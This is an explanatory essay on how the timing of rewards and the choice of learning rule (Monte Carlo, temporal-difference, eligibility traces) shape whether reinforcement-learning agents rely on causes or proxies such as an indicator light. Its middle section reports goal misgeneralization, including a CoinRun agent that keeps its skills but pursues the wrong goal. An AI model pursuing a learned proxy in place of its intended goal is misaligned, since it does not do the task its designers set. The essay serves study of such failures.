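# How the Timing of Rewards and Other Signals Affects Which Features a Learning System Relies On

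## Background: delays, causes and proxies

Machine-learning systems, animals and people all learn from signals that arrive some time after the events they concern. The delay affects how fast a learner improves. It may also affect which features of the situation the learner relies on, because other events can happen between a cause and its reward.

Suppose a software agent in a simulated workshop can open a valve that lets water run into a tank. Twenty steps later the tank is full, a float in it switches on an indicator light, and a reward follows immediately. The full tank causes the reward, and the light plays no part. After enough practice the agent opens the valve every time. It may have learned to value filling the tank or to value the light, but its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the two occur together.

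### Terms

The workshop is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount of 5 per cent a step, a reward of 1 twenty steps away adds about 0.36 to the return. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's action from what it observes. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state.

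A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as the water level, the light or the colour of the workshop wall. A causal feature, such as the water level, reflects what brings about the outcome, so acting on it still works when other correlations change. A proxy, such as the light, is correlated with the outcome in training but does not bring it about. A proxy becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it and therefore fails once the correlation breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they use it for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them elsewhere.

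Credit assignment means working out which earlier events or actions deserve credit for a later reward. Most algorithms learn action values, which, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, measure only a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes. This correlation is easier to learn than causal influence but less reliable when the environment changes. Many methods also treat closeness in time as a sign of cause, using formulas that give an action more credit the nearer it is to the reward, whether or not it contributed. The light is right next to the reward and the valve is twenty steps away, so there is reason to suspect that delay favours the light.

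During training, a reward is certain whenever the lamp is lit, so an accurate value function has to rate that state highly. It would be wrong to rate a lit lamp above an empty tank just as highly, but ordinary training never includes that case.

### Four kinds of timing

The word "delay" covers several quantities that an experimenter can vary separately. Effect delay is the time from an event to the outcome it causes, here the twenty steps the tank takes to fill. It can be much longer, and *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) gives the example of a podcast recommendation that introduces a listener to a show and affects whether that person is still active on the service months later.

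Feedback delay is the time between an outcome and the reward, rating or label that reports it. In the workshop example, it is close to zero, and a careless action can still spoil the result while the tank is filling. If the tank filled instantly and the reward came twenty steps later, the total wait would hardly change, but nothing the agent did during those steps would affect the result, and a good learner would have to ignore all of it. Pignatelli and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. In some tasks, the decisive action needs other actions after it, as when an agent picks up a key and must later open a door with it. In others, the later decisions make no real difference and the outcome is revealed late.

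A designer can also choose when a by-product appears, making the light come on two steps after the valve opens, or five steps after the reward, without changing the tank or the payment. This lag determines whether the proxy falls between the cause and the reward, and which choices the proxy can influence directly. A light that comes on after the valve opens cannot prompt the opening, though it can prompt whatever the agent does next. The brake light on a dashboard raises this problem for systems that learn to drive by copying people. The video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, contains an accidental lagging proxy. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and that the correlation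 between their heights exceeds 99 per cent.

The remaining quantity is the spacing between rewards, which researchers often confuse with delay. Suppose the workshop had a long row of tanks and the agent opened a new valve at every step, with each reward arriving twenty steps later. After the first twenty steps, the agent would receive a reward at every step, so rewards would be frequent even though all of them were delayed. A reward that comes once in a thousand steps, immediately after the act that earned it, is rare but not delayed. An experiment that moves every reward to the end of an episode changes both spacing and delay, so its result may be due to either.

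Control researchers often divide delays differently, into observation delay (the agent sees an old state), action delay (a chosen action takes effect later) and reward delay (the agent collects the reward later). *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) takes this division from Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. The division suits controller design but is too coarse for studying proxies, because "reward delay" covers both a slow effect and a slow report, and "observation delay" delays the whole observation rather than one by-product.

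### Three results of delay

Delay can slow learning, so that the learner needs more experience to reach a given level of performance. Corcoll and colleagues explain that standard algorithms at first credit whatever occurred near the reward, but given enough episodes, the agent may average out these false connections and recover the true ones. They also ran an experiment in Crafter, a game in which the player gathers resources and works through a tree of technologies. They added up the rewards for those technologies and gave the agent the total at the end of the episode. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored close to random play at every episode length they tried, from 150 to 1,000 steps.

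A score like that is good evidence only of slow or failed learning. Suppose a narrower pipe makes the workshop tank take two hundred steps to fill, and the agent's score after a fixed amount of training drops by half. An agent slowly learning about the tank would produce the same curve as one slowly learning about the light. If more training brings the score back up, the recovery still doesn't show which one the agent learned about, because both agents end by opening the valve and collecting the full reward.

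A model's reliance on a feature is how much its behaviour changes when that feature changes and all others stay fixed. Two agents with identical scores can rely on completely different features, so delay might increase an agent's reliance on a proxy without lowering its training score.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in a new setting. It may lose its capabilities and do nothing sensible, or it may keep them and use them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. The paper's formal criterion is whether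 the agent's path through the new setting is more probable for something that maximises a reward than for a fixed rule that optimises nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system.

A system can rely on a proxy without adopting it as a goal. A workshop agent that uses the light as a cue may struggle when the bulb fails, whereas an agent that has the light as its goal would cross the room to a switch that turns on the lamp, and leave the valve shut. The Pong agents seem closer to the first case. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing, agents that had scored well fell to the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues call this problem "goal misalignment", but by the criterion of Langosco and colleagues it looks like lost capability, since the agents did not go on to do something else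 well.

Neither experiment varied a delay. Delfosse and colleagues favour an explanation other than delay for the Pong agents' preference: the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle is steadier to track.

### Breaking the correlation

The usual test of a trained model, on data it has not seen, cannot show which feature the model relies on if the new data come from the same source, because they carry the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task in which a simple network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could have done so by judging shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller) or using position. When the experimenters changed the positions,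 its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to use position.

If two rules give different answers in only 1 per cent of cases, their accuracies cannot differ by more than one percentage point, however large the test. In the workshop, a thousand new episodes in which the light comes on just as the tank fills are no better than ten for telling whether the agent relies on the light or the full tank. This problem particularly affects reinforcement learning because, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, its benchmarks typically train and test an agent in the same environment.

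Deliberately breaking the correlation can reveal which feature an agent relies on. In the workshop, the experimenter switches the light on while the tank is empty and the valve is closed. An agent that relies on the water level opens the valve, while one that relies on the light may behave as though the work were done. The reverse test removes the bulb and leaves the tank working. Waiting for the light to fail by itself would be a weaker test, because whatever put it out, such as a power cut, might also have stopped the water.

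Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, carried out such a test on robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In one simulated task the robot had to place a cube on a mat to its left or its right, as instructed. During training a brown background always went with "left" and a white one with "right". The experimenters then crossed the pairs. They counted how often the robot did as instructed, and separately how often it attempted the task that matched the background. The second count turned out to be indispensable:

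| Policy | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Followed the background, crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |

Both policies nearly always failed on the crossed pairs. π0.5 had let the background replace the instruction. SmolVLA was upset by the unfamiliar combination, so its behaviour did depend on the background in some way, but it never used the background to choose a side. A drop in score after an intervention therefore does not establish that a model was following the proxy; one has to see what the model did instead. (The background was visible from the start, so the experiment bears on how to measure reliance and not on delay.)

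Conversely, the score can fail to reveal that a system relies on a cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examines language-model agents that can use tools such as web search, and compares their choices on the same question with and without an irrelevant cue. An agent may run a needless search because of the cue, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so its final score doesn't drop.

An agent may also do worse in an altered setting because the setting is harder. Blüml and colleagues addressed this by making Atari games easier, for example by stopping all the cars on a road that the player has to cross. People who had practised the original games improved on 13 of the 15 altered ones. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from raw screen images, lost more than half its performance on ten of them. Greater difficulty cannot explain that loss, but a general loss of performance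 does not show which feature the agent relied on. Identifying the feature requires a narrow change, as in their version of Pong, where the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent.

Inspecting a model's internals cannot replace the intervention. For the Pong agents, maps of which parts of the screen mattered highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sound play. In the robot study, a training method made π0 stop following the proxy, but information about the proxy could still be read from the network's visual representations, which shows that a network can encode a feature without acting on it.

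An agent's value function and policy may depend on different things. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's value estimates rose near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. They then made the wall passable. If the policy had followed the value function, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. So in the workshop, a value estimate that jumps when the light comes on is not enough to show that the agent would act to switch it on.

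## How learning rules spread credit over time

The value estimates that rose near the wall in CoinRun came from a learning rule, and such rules differ mainly in how far back in time a single reward changes the estimates. A shorter version of the workshop makes them easy to compare. The agent opens the valve at step 0, the light comes on at step 9, and a reward of 1 arrives at step 10. For now the agent can see everything, and each moment is a separate state with its own table entry, which starts at zero. The discount, γ, is 0.99, so a reward loses 1 per cent of its value for each step of waiting. An update moves an entry a fraction α of the way towards a target, where α is the step size. "Credit" here means the size of that move before multiplying by α.

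### From whole returns to single steps

Monte Carlo learning waits for the episode to end. It then adds up the discounted rewards that followed each moment t, and moves the estimate V towards that total:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(sₜ)]

A reward reaches an event k steps earlier in a single update, multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. The light comes one step before the reward and gets a credit of 1. The valve comes ten steps before it and gets 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, so the delay reduces its credit only slightly. The drawback is noise, because everything that happens between the valve and the end of the episode also affects the total. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the variance of the outcome grows with the time in between.

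Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained it with a forecaster who estimates every day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional method compares Monday's forecast with Saturday's weather. A TD method compares it with Tuesday's forecast: if Monday's was 50 per cent and Tuesday's is 75 per cent, the method raises its forecast for days like Monday, whatever happens on Saturday. In the notation of rewards, the one-step version is

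δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

The quantity δ is the TD error. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is known as bootstrapping.

In the first episode every estimate is zero, so the only TD error is at step 9, where the reward arrives. The light gets a credit of 1 and the valve gets nothing. In the second episode the state at step 8 gains a little, because the state after it now has some value. The credit moves back one state per episode and reaches the valve in the tenth. The amount that reaches it is tiny, because each state takes only a fraction α of what its successor has gained. With a step size of 0.1, the light's entry gets halfway to its final value in 7 episodes, while the valve's needs 97. After 20 episodes the light's entry is at 0.88 and the valve's is below 0.00001.

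An n-step return is a compromise between these two rules. It adds up the next n real rewards and uses an estimate for the rest. In the first episode, a reward reaches an event k steps earlier only if k is no greater than n, and it is again multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. With n = 5, the states from step 5 onwards all get credit in the first episode, and the valve gets credit in the second. With n = 10, the valve gets credit in the first episode.

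### Eligibility traces and the discount

Eligibility traces, used in a method called TD(λ), replace that sharp cut-off with a gradual decline. Each state has a trace, a number that goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. Whenever a TD error occurs, the value of every state in the table changes in proportion to its trace. A reward's effect on an event k steps earlier is multiplied by (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹.

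The valve's credit decays for nine steps between its visit and the TD error at step 9. With λ = 0.9, the valve gets (0.99 × 0.9)⁹, or about 0.35, times as much credit as the light. With λ = 0.5, it gets (0.99 × 0.5)⁹, or about 0.002, times as much.

A short piece of algebra connects the rules. If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error is a sum of TD errors, because the intermediate estimates cancel:

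Gₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

TD(λ) multiplies each successive term by another factor of λ. Setting λ to 1 restores the Monte Carlo rule, and setting it to 0 leaves only the first term, which is one-step TD. Sutton used the same cancellation to prove that, when predictions are weighted sums of features, TD(1) makes exactly the same changes as supervised learning on the final outcome.

The discount and the trace parameter both appear in these formulas, but they have different effects. The discount is part of the definition of the return, so it changes what the agent is trying to maximise. A discount of 0.5 would reduce the valve's value to 0.002, and even a discount of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.39, so an agent would rightly prefer an immediate reward of 0.4 to filling the tank. Further training would not change this, because the goal itself is different. The trace parameter affects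 only how the estimates approach their targets, which they may or may not reach.

### Where the early bias fades

Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied the assumption behind all these rules that events closer to a reward deserve more credit. They call a rule weakly recent if the weight it puts on TD errors never increases with time. Monte Carlo, n-step and λ-returns all qualify. They proved that any such rule converges to the correct value function when the agent has a table of fully observed states, learns about the policy it is following, and visits every state often enough with a suitably shrinking step size.

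In the workshop, the correct values are 1 for the light and 0.91 for the valve, whichever rule the agent uses. The early preference for the light shrinks to the 9 per cent difference caused by discounting.

The light gains value before the valve does, but this temporary lead does no harm when values are stored in a table. The light and the valve have separate entries, so credit given to the light is not taken from the valve. When the agent is at the valve, it compares opening it with leaving it shut, and the value of a later moment matters only as a sign of where each choice leads. One-step TD needs the light to gain value early because it passes that value back to the valve.

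Irrelevant actions are a bigger problem. In the key-and-door task, an agent may wander for hundreds of steps before it reaches the door, and the last few aimless steps then get more credit than picking up the key. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest that crediting actions by closeness in time may be reasonable once the policy is nearly optimal, but it is wrong in early exploration, when useful actions often come long before their rewards. Varied experience averages the mistake out. Corcoll and colleagues explained that if the agent turns left just before the door in half of its successful episodes and in half of its failures, the average return after a left turn is no better than after a right turn. Averaging works only if the irrelevant event sometimes occurs without the reward, so it can't correct the credit given to a light that always appears with the reward.

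A learning rule can build in a known delay. If effects always take ten steps, for example, the rule could give most credit to whatever happened ten steps earlier. Daley and colleagues found that the simplest version, which corrects each state with the TD error from a fixed number of steps later, can fail even when values are stored in a table and the state is fully observed. Their example has two states and no rewards, so both values should be zero. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6, the discount is 0.9, and the delay is one step.

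Suppose the estimates start at 1 and −1. The high estimate should fall, but it is usually updated with the error from the low state, which is positive. On average, a full update therefore raises the high estimate from 1 to about 1.21 and lowers the low estimate by the same amount, and the two keep moving apart. Daley and colleagues conclude that credit of this kind would need a different reinforcement signal from the TD error.

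How far back the credit extends matters more than how smoothly it declines. Daley and colleagues used a row of 19 states, where an agent wandered at random until it reached a penalty at one end or a reward at the other. They cut the trace off after 10 or 20 time steps and adjusted λ to keep the expected speed of learning the same. At larger step sizes, the shortened traces did worse than the full one. Traces that fell in flat stages did slightly better than smooth ones.

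### Where it lasts: hidden state

The convergence proof requires that the current observation contain everything relevant to the future. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when it doesn't. One of their examples is the T-maze, a corridor with a junction at the far end. The starting square is blue or red with equal probability, and its colour indicates which way the agent should turn at the junction. The corridor squares all look alike, and the junction looks the same whichever colour the starting square was.

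Suppose an agent chooses up two times in three regardless of the colour it saw earlier. Up is correct after blue and down is correct after red. A correct turn earns a reward of 1, a wrong turn earns 0, and discounting is negligible. The average return is then 2/3 after blue and 1/3 after red, and Monte Carlo learning finds both values. One-step TD gives blue and red the same value, 1/2, however long it trains. It updates the value of each coloured square from the value of the next square, which is plain corridor whichever colour came before. Blue and red precede the corridor equally often, so its value averages over the two cases, and the early cue gets no credit.

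The workshop can fail in the same way. If the valve handle springs back after use and the tank is opaque, the agent sees the same room from step 1 to step 8 whether or not it opened the valve. For an agent that opens the valve in half of its episodes, the last two columns of the table give the advantage, after unlimited training, of opening it over leaving it shut.

| Rule | Valve's credit as a share of the light's, first episode | Final advantage, everything visible | Final advantage, valve and tank hidden |
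|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.91 | 0.003 |
| One-step TD | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |

When the tank is hidden, the bias from the first episode persists almost unchanged to the last. An advantage of 0.003 still has the right sign, and a noiseless agent would act on it, but a little randomness in the rewards would outweigh it.

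So far the agent only fails to learn about the cause, but a small change makes it prefer the proxy. In the changed version, the agent can see the valve and the rising water clearly, but the glare of the light hides the tank once the light is on. A new test button turns on the light at the next step without adding water, and no reward follows. When the light is on, the agent cannot tell whether the tank is full or empty, so one-step TD gives both cases the same value, p, the proportion of times that a reward followed the light. It then passes p back to whatever turned on the light. The button is one step before the light and gets 0.99p, while the valve is nine steps before it and gets 0.91p. As long as p is above zero, the agent rates the useless button above the valve.

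In this case, the learner prefers the button only because the valve takes longer to produce the light. Monte Carlo learning gives the valve 0.91 and the button 0. TD(0.9) also correctly favors the valve, giving it 0.87 and the button 0.05 if half of the lit lights were followed by reward. Bootstrapping through an ambiguous observation causes the error, and even a moderately long trace largely removes it.

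Allen and colleagues used this disagreement between the rules to test for partial observability. Their λ-discrepancy is the difference between the values that two settings of λ produce. They proved that it is zero when every observation identifies the underlying state. In a partially observed task, if it is non-zero for at least one policy, it is non-zero for almost every policy. But it can also be zero for every policy in some partially observed tasks. In one they call Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn and must act on whether they match. Every observation has an average return of zero, so the two settings give the same values even though the agent needs memory. Giving the agent one bit of randomly set memory almost always made the discrepancy non-zero.

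Memory also solves this problem, because an agent that remembers opening the valve can distinguish its situation from one in which it did not. Allen and colleagues trained agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and penalised any difference between two value estimates computed with different λ. On four tasks that require memory, these agents learned faster and finished with higher scores than agents with the same kind of network and no penalty. A recurrent network does not necessarily learn to store the right information on its own. In the larger version of RockSample, where an agent must keep track of which rocks it has already sampled, the agents without the penalty quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

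### Learning from one's own actions

Even a correct action value can reflect a correlation rather than the action's effect. For example, people who visit the doctor are more likely to be ill, but staying away would not make them healthier. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own exploration does not mistake such correlations for causal effects.

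Schulte and Poupart start from the fact that a reward comes after an action and so cannot have caused it. If an action and a later reward are correlated, either the action affects the reward or something earlier affects both. An earlier common cause that the learner does not observe is a confounder. An exploring agent chooses its actions from what it observes, perhaps with some random choices mixed in, so it has observed everything that influenced them. Once it takes those observations into account, no hidden common cause remains. The probability of a reward given that the agent took an action then equals the probability of a reward if something forced the agent to take it. Schulte and Poupart prove this equality for rewards and next states, and extend it to action values.

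They illustrate the opposite case with a football player and a coach. Half of all players and half of all goalkeepers are healthy. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unhealthy. The coach can see where players stand but not whether they are healthy. Shots from close range go in half the time, so the coach may expect the same success rate after ordering a player at that range to shoot. The true rate is a quarter, because half of the players who receive the order are unhealthy and will miss. Players who know their own health avoid this mistake, because a healthy player close to the goal scores half the time whether they chose to shoot or were ordered to.

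Confounding therefore arises only when the data comes from others who acted on information the learner lacks. Records of Go games avoid this problem because the board shows everything the players could see. Drone footage of traffic is confounded if drivers braked in response to tail lights that the footage does not show. More training on the same records fixes slow credit assignment, because each replay of an episode passes the reward further back, but it does not remove confounding. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) addresses confounded records with proximal learning, a statistical method that uses only observable variables to recover causal effects despite a hidden common cause. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers agents that start from recorded data and then refine their policies through their own experiments.

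When an agent's value function observes only part of the situation, even data the agent generated itself can be confounded. A T-maze agent might learn to remember a colour, going up after blue and down after red. If its value function receives only the current observation, it will estimate that going up succeeds 100 per cent of the time, because every upward turn in its experience was a success. Forcing the agent to go up would succeed only half the time. The data are confounded because the agent's memory influenced its actions and the value function cannot see that memory. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) allows for this by counting the agent's memory among the observed variables. Its condition is that the learner could itself carry out the policy that produced the data, which a value function without memory could not do.

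The equality can also hold without making the learned values correct. The T-maze agent that ignores the colour has no confounder, and its estimate that an upward turn succeeds half the time is correct as a causal claim about junctions in general, but one-step TD still gives the blue square the wrong value. Schulte and Poupart define action values through the same step-by-step recursion that TD uses, and where observations hide part of the state, they first average over the hidden part. Their proof shows that the observed and causal versions of this average are equal, but not that the average equals the true return.

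### Correlations that never break

The theorem is about the effects of actions, and the light is not an action. An agent that explores freely can correctly learn that opening the valve causes a higher chance of reward. To learn whether the reward depends on the water or the light, it would still have to break the correlation between them. Its exploration might do this if the room contains a light switch. But if the agent acts at random on one step in ten, with four possible actions, and using the switch requires five particular moves that it would not otherwise make, the probability of making them in a row is about one in 100 million.

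If the agent stores its values in a table, the missing experience does little harm in training. The state where the light is on and the tank is empty has its own entry, which stays at zero until the agent visits that state. A neural network instead computes values from features that many states share, so the value it gives the unvisited state depends on how it divided the credit between the features.

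The simplest case has two features, each with its own weight. The open valve stays in view from step 0 to step 9, and the light is on only at step 9. TD(λ) credits each feature for every step at which it was present. In the first episode with λ = 0.9, the valve's ten fading contributions add up to about 6.3 times the light's credit, whereas in the tabular case the moment of opening got only 0.35 times as much as the light. With λ = 0.5 the ratio is about 2, and with one-step TD the two features gain equally. If the cause stays visible throughout, a delay before the reward therefore favours the light much less than in the tabular case, and may favour the cause.

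The final weights depend on which steps the training covers. If Monte Carlo training covers all ten steps equally, the valve ends with a weight of 0.95 and the light with 0.05, because the predicted value must already be high at steps when the light is off. The agent would then assign a value of only 0.05 to a lit light with the valve shut. If training covers only step 9, the two features are always on together, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. If both weights start at zero, the updates raise them equally until each reaches 0.5, and further training on step 9 alone will not change them.

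## Why a network settles on one predictive feature and not another

The equal split at step 9 depended on the valve and the light both entering the model as 0 or 1. Suppose a brighter lamp enters as 2 instead of 1. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the light's weight grows twice as fast as the valve's, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the prediction. By the time the prediction is right, the light contributes 0.8 of it and the valve 0.2, even though the two features predict the reward equally well.

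### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, named the two properties involved. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

To vary a feature's availability separately from how informative it was, the researchers generated artificial examples from two classes. Each example had two numerical features, a core feature and a potential shortcut. The core feature's sign indicated the correct class 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut's sign did so between just over 50 and 90 per cent of the time. They then embedded each feature in a 100-number input along its own random direction, with the shortcut up to 64 times as strong as the core feature. The extra strength made the shortcut more available but no more informative.

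Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including many where the features pointed to opposite classes. They measured reliance on the shortcut as how closely the network's decisions followed the shortcut's sign, minus how closely they followed the core feature's sign. Some reliance can be sensible, because a second imperfect feature may improve a guess, so they subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier. They called the remainder shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

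When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was strong enough, they relied on it more than on the better predictor. The paper illustrates one case in which the bias was 0.53. With a shortcut 64 times as strong and right 85 per cent of the time, deeper networks had a larger bias.

Linear networks had little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. When two features sometimes disagree, a linear model has only one best pair of weights, and the scale of the inputs affects only how fast training reaches it. At step 9 the valve and the light never disagreed, so brightness could determine how even a linear model divided the weight between them. For wide two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Hermann and colleagues showed under simplifying assumptions that the network is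 more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's strength and *μ* grows with its predictivity. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04, so a shortcut with the lower predictivity would need to be only 1.24 times as strong to overtake the better predictor. However, the difference appears only in a ninth-order term, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

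The same bias also appeared in image classification. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. Enlarging the shortcut object biased the network towards it, even when its colour predicted the label less well than the other object's colour. They also used photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Turning the background grey or removing patches of it raised that accuracy again.

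### Two ways delay can enter

None of these experiments involved time, so applying them to delay is an inference. Delay could lower the cause's predictivity, because other events happen between the cause and the reward. It could also lower the cause's availability, because the network has to retain information about an input that is no longer present.

To calculate the first effect, suppose the agent opens the valve in half of its episodes, and at every step there is a 5 per cent chance that someone else sets the tank to full or empty by tossing a coin. The correlation between opening the valve and being rewarded for a full tank is then multiplied by 0.95 at each step. The light is controlled by a faulty switch that correctly registers whether the tank is full at the end nine times in ten, so its correlation with the reward is 0.80 however long the wait. The valve is the better predictor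 after four steps, when its correlation is 0.81, but the light is better after five, when the valve's correlation has dropped to 0.77.

| Steps from valve to reward | Valve's correlation with reward | Light's correlation with reward | Best weight on valve | Best weight on light | Variation in reward explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 77% |
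| 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 66% |

The weights are those of the best linear prediction from both features, in standardised units. They change gradually, with no jump between four steps and five. A model that must answer yes or no, however, does best by following the more accurate feature whenever the two disagree, so it should switch completely from the valve to the light between four steps and five.

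The model has made no mistake in either case. A forecaster with these weights would have no shortcut bias by Hermann and colleagues' measure, because an optimal classifier would use the light in the same way. The harm comes later, if an agent acts on the light or the switch that drives it stops working.

Interference during the wait weakens the valve's correlation. If nobody else touched the tank, the correlation would stay at 1 however long the wait was. A pure feedback delay also leaves the true link intact, but it can weaken the link that the learner measures. Suppose the learner adds up all later rewards, and twenty unrelated ones arrive before the valve's own reward, each with a tenth of that reward's variance. The valve's correlation with the total falls from 1 to 0.58. For a light followed by just one such unrelated reward, the correlation falls only to 0.95.

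The second effect, on availability, depends on how the network remembers. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, studied recurrent networks that receive a brief cue, wait, and then respond according to it. In a simplified mathematical model of one way to hold the cue in memory, they found a maximum learning rate above which training fails. This maximum is inversely proportional to the delay raised to a power between 4 and 5, so doubling the delay divides it by 16 to 32. They also trained more than 35,000 networks to check such scaling laws, and found that the networks learned a version of the task that required no delayed output with little or no difficulty. These results support the claim that a remembered cause is harder to learn, but because the task had no competing proxy, they don't show whether a network would rely on one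 instead.

A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can look back directly at anything in its input window. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) compares a Transformer with RWKV-7, a recurrent model, on a task where the model reads a list of records and then has to recall one. A cue at the start indicates which record will matter. The Transformer recalled everything within its training length of 1,024 records, with or without the cue. RWKV-7 needed the cue once the records exceeded the capacity of its internal state. Delay should therefore reduce a cause's availability much more in a recurrent agent with a small memory than in a Transformer that still has the cue in view. The effect of the cue also depended on the number of records used in training. One RWKV-7 model gained at most 0.04 in recall from the cue after training on up to 512 records, but 0.79 after training on up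 to 1,024.

Delay also resembles what Hermann and colleagues call nesting. In one experiment, they passed the core feature through layers of random nonlinear transformation and left the shortcut near the surface. The networks relied more on the shortcut, although the two features were equally strong. A recurrent network that carries a memory for twenty steps applies its transformation twenty times, so an old event may behave like a deeply nested feature. Nobody has tested this comparison in these studies.

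The two effects may also reinforce each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly a shortcut correlated with the label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with the correlation. If the same holds for causes, interference during a delay would make the cause both less predictive and harder to extract.

### How the horizon of the target shapes hidden features

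Delay also affects what a learner learns first. The light's early lead under one-step TD did no lasting harm in a table. But a neural network builds hidden features (intermediate quantities it computes from the input), and the early targets determine which ones it builds first. Early in training in the workshop, the target is high when the light is on and close to zero otherwise, so a feature that detects the light is enough to predict it.

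Features learned early tend to keep an advantage. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to compute several features of the same input. Even after the networks had learned all the features, the order of learning affected how much of the internal representation each one took up, which is not the same as how much a network relies on it. *Representation biases* (2025), another account of the same line of work, adds that training a network on the harder feature first narrowed the gap between hard and easy features, though learning order did not explain all of it.

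Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what TD learns first. They split the value function into patterns over the states. A smooth pattern hardly changes from one state to the next, and a rough one changes a lot. In a table, the error in each pattern shrinks as

error at time *t* = initial error × exp(−*t*(1 − γ*λ*))

where *λ* is close to 1 for smooth patterns and can be as low as −1 for rough ones. (This *λ* is an eigenvalue of the environment's transitions and has nothing to do with the trace parameter.) With γ = 0.99, the smoothest pattern converges at a rate of 0.01 and the roughest at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. Under Monte Carlo learning every pattern converges at a rate of 1. TD compares each state's estimate with the next one, so if all the estimates are too low by the same amount, the two errors almost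 cancel and the update is tiny.

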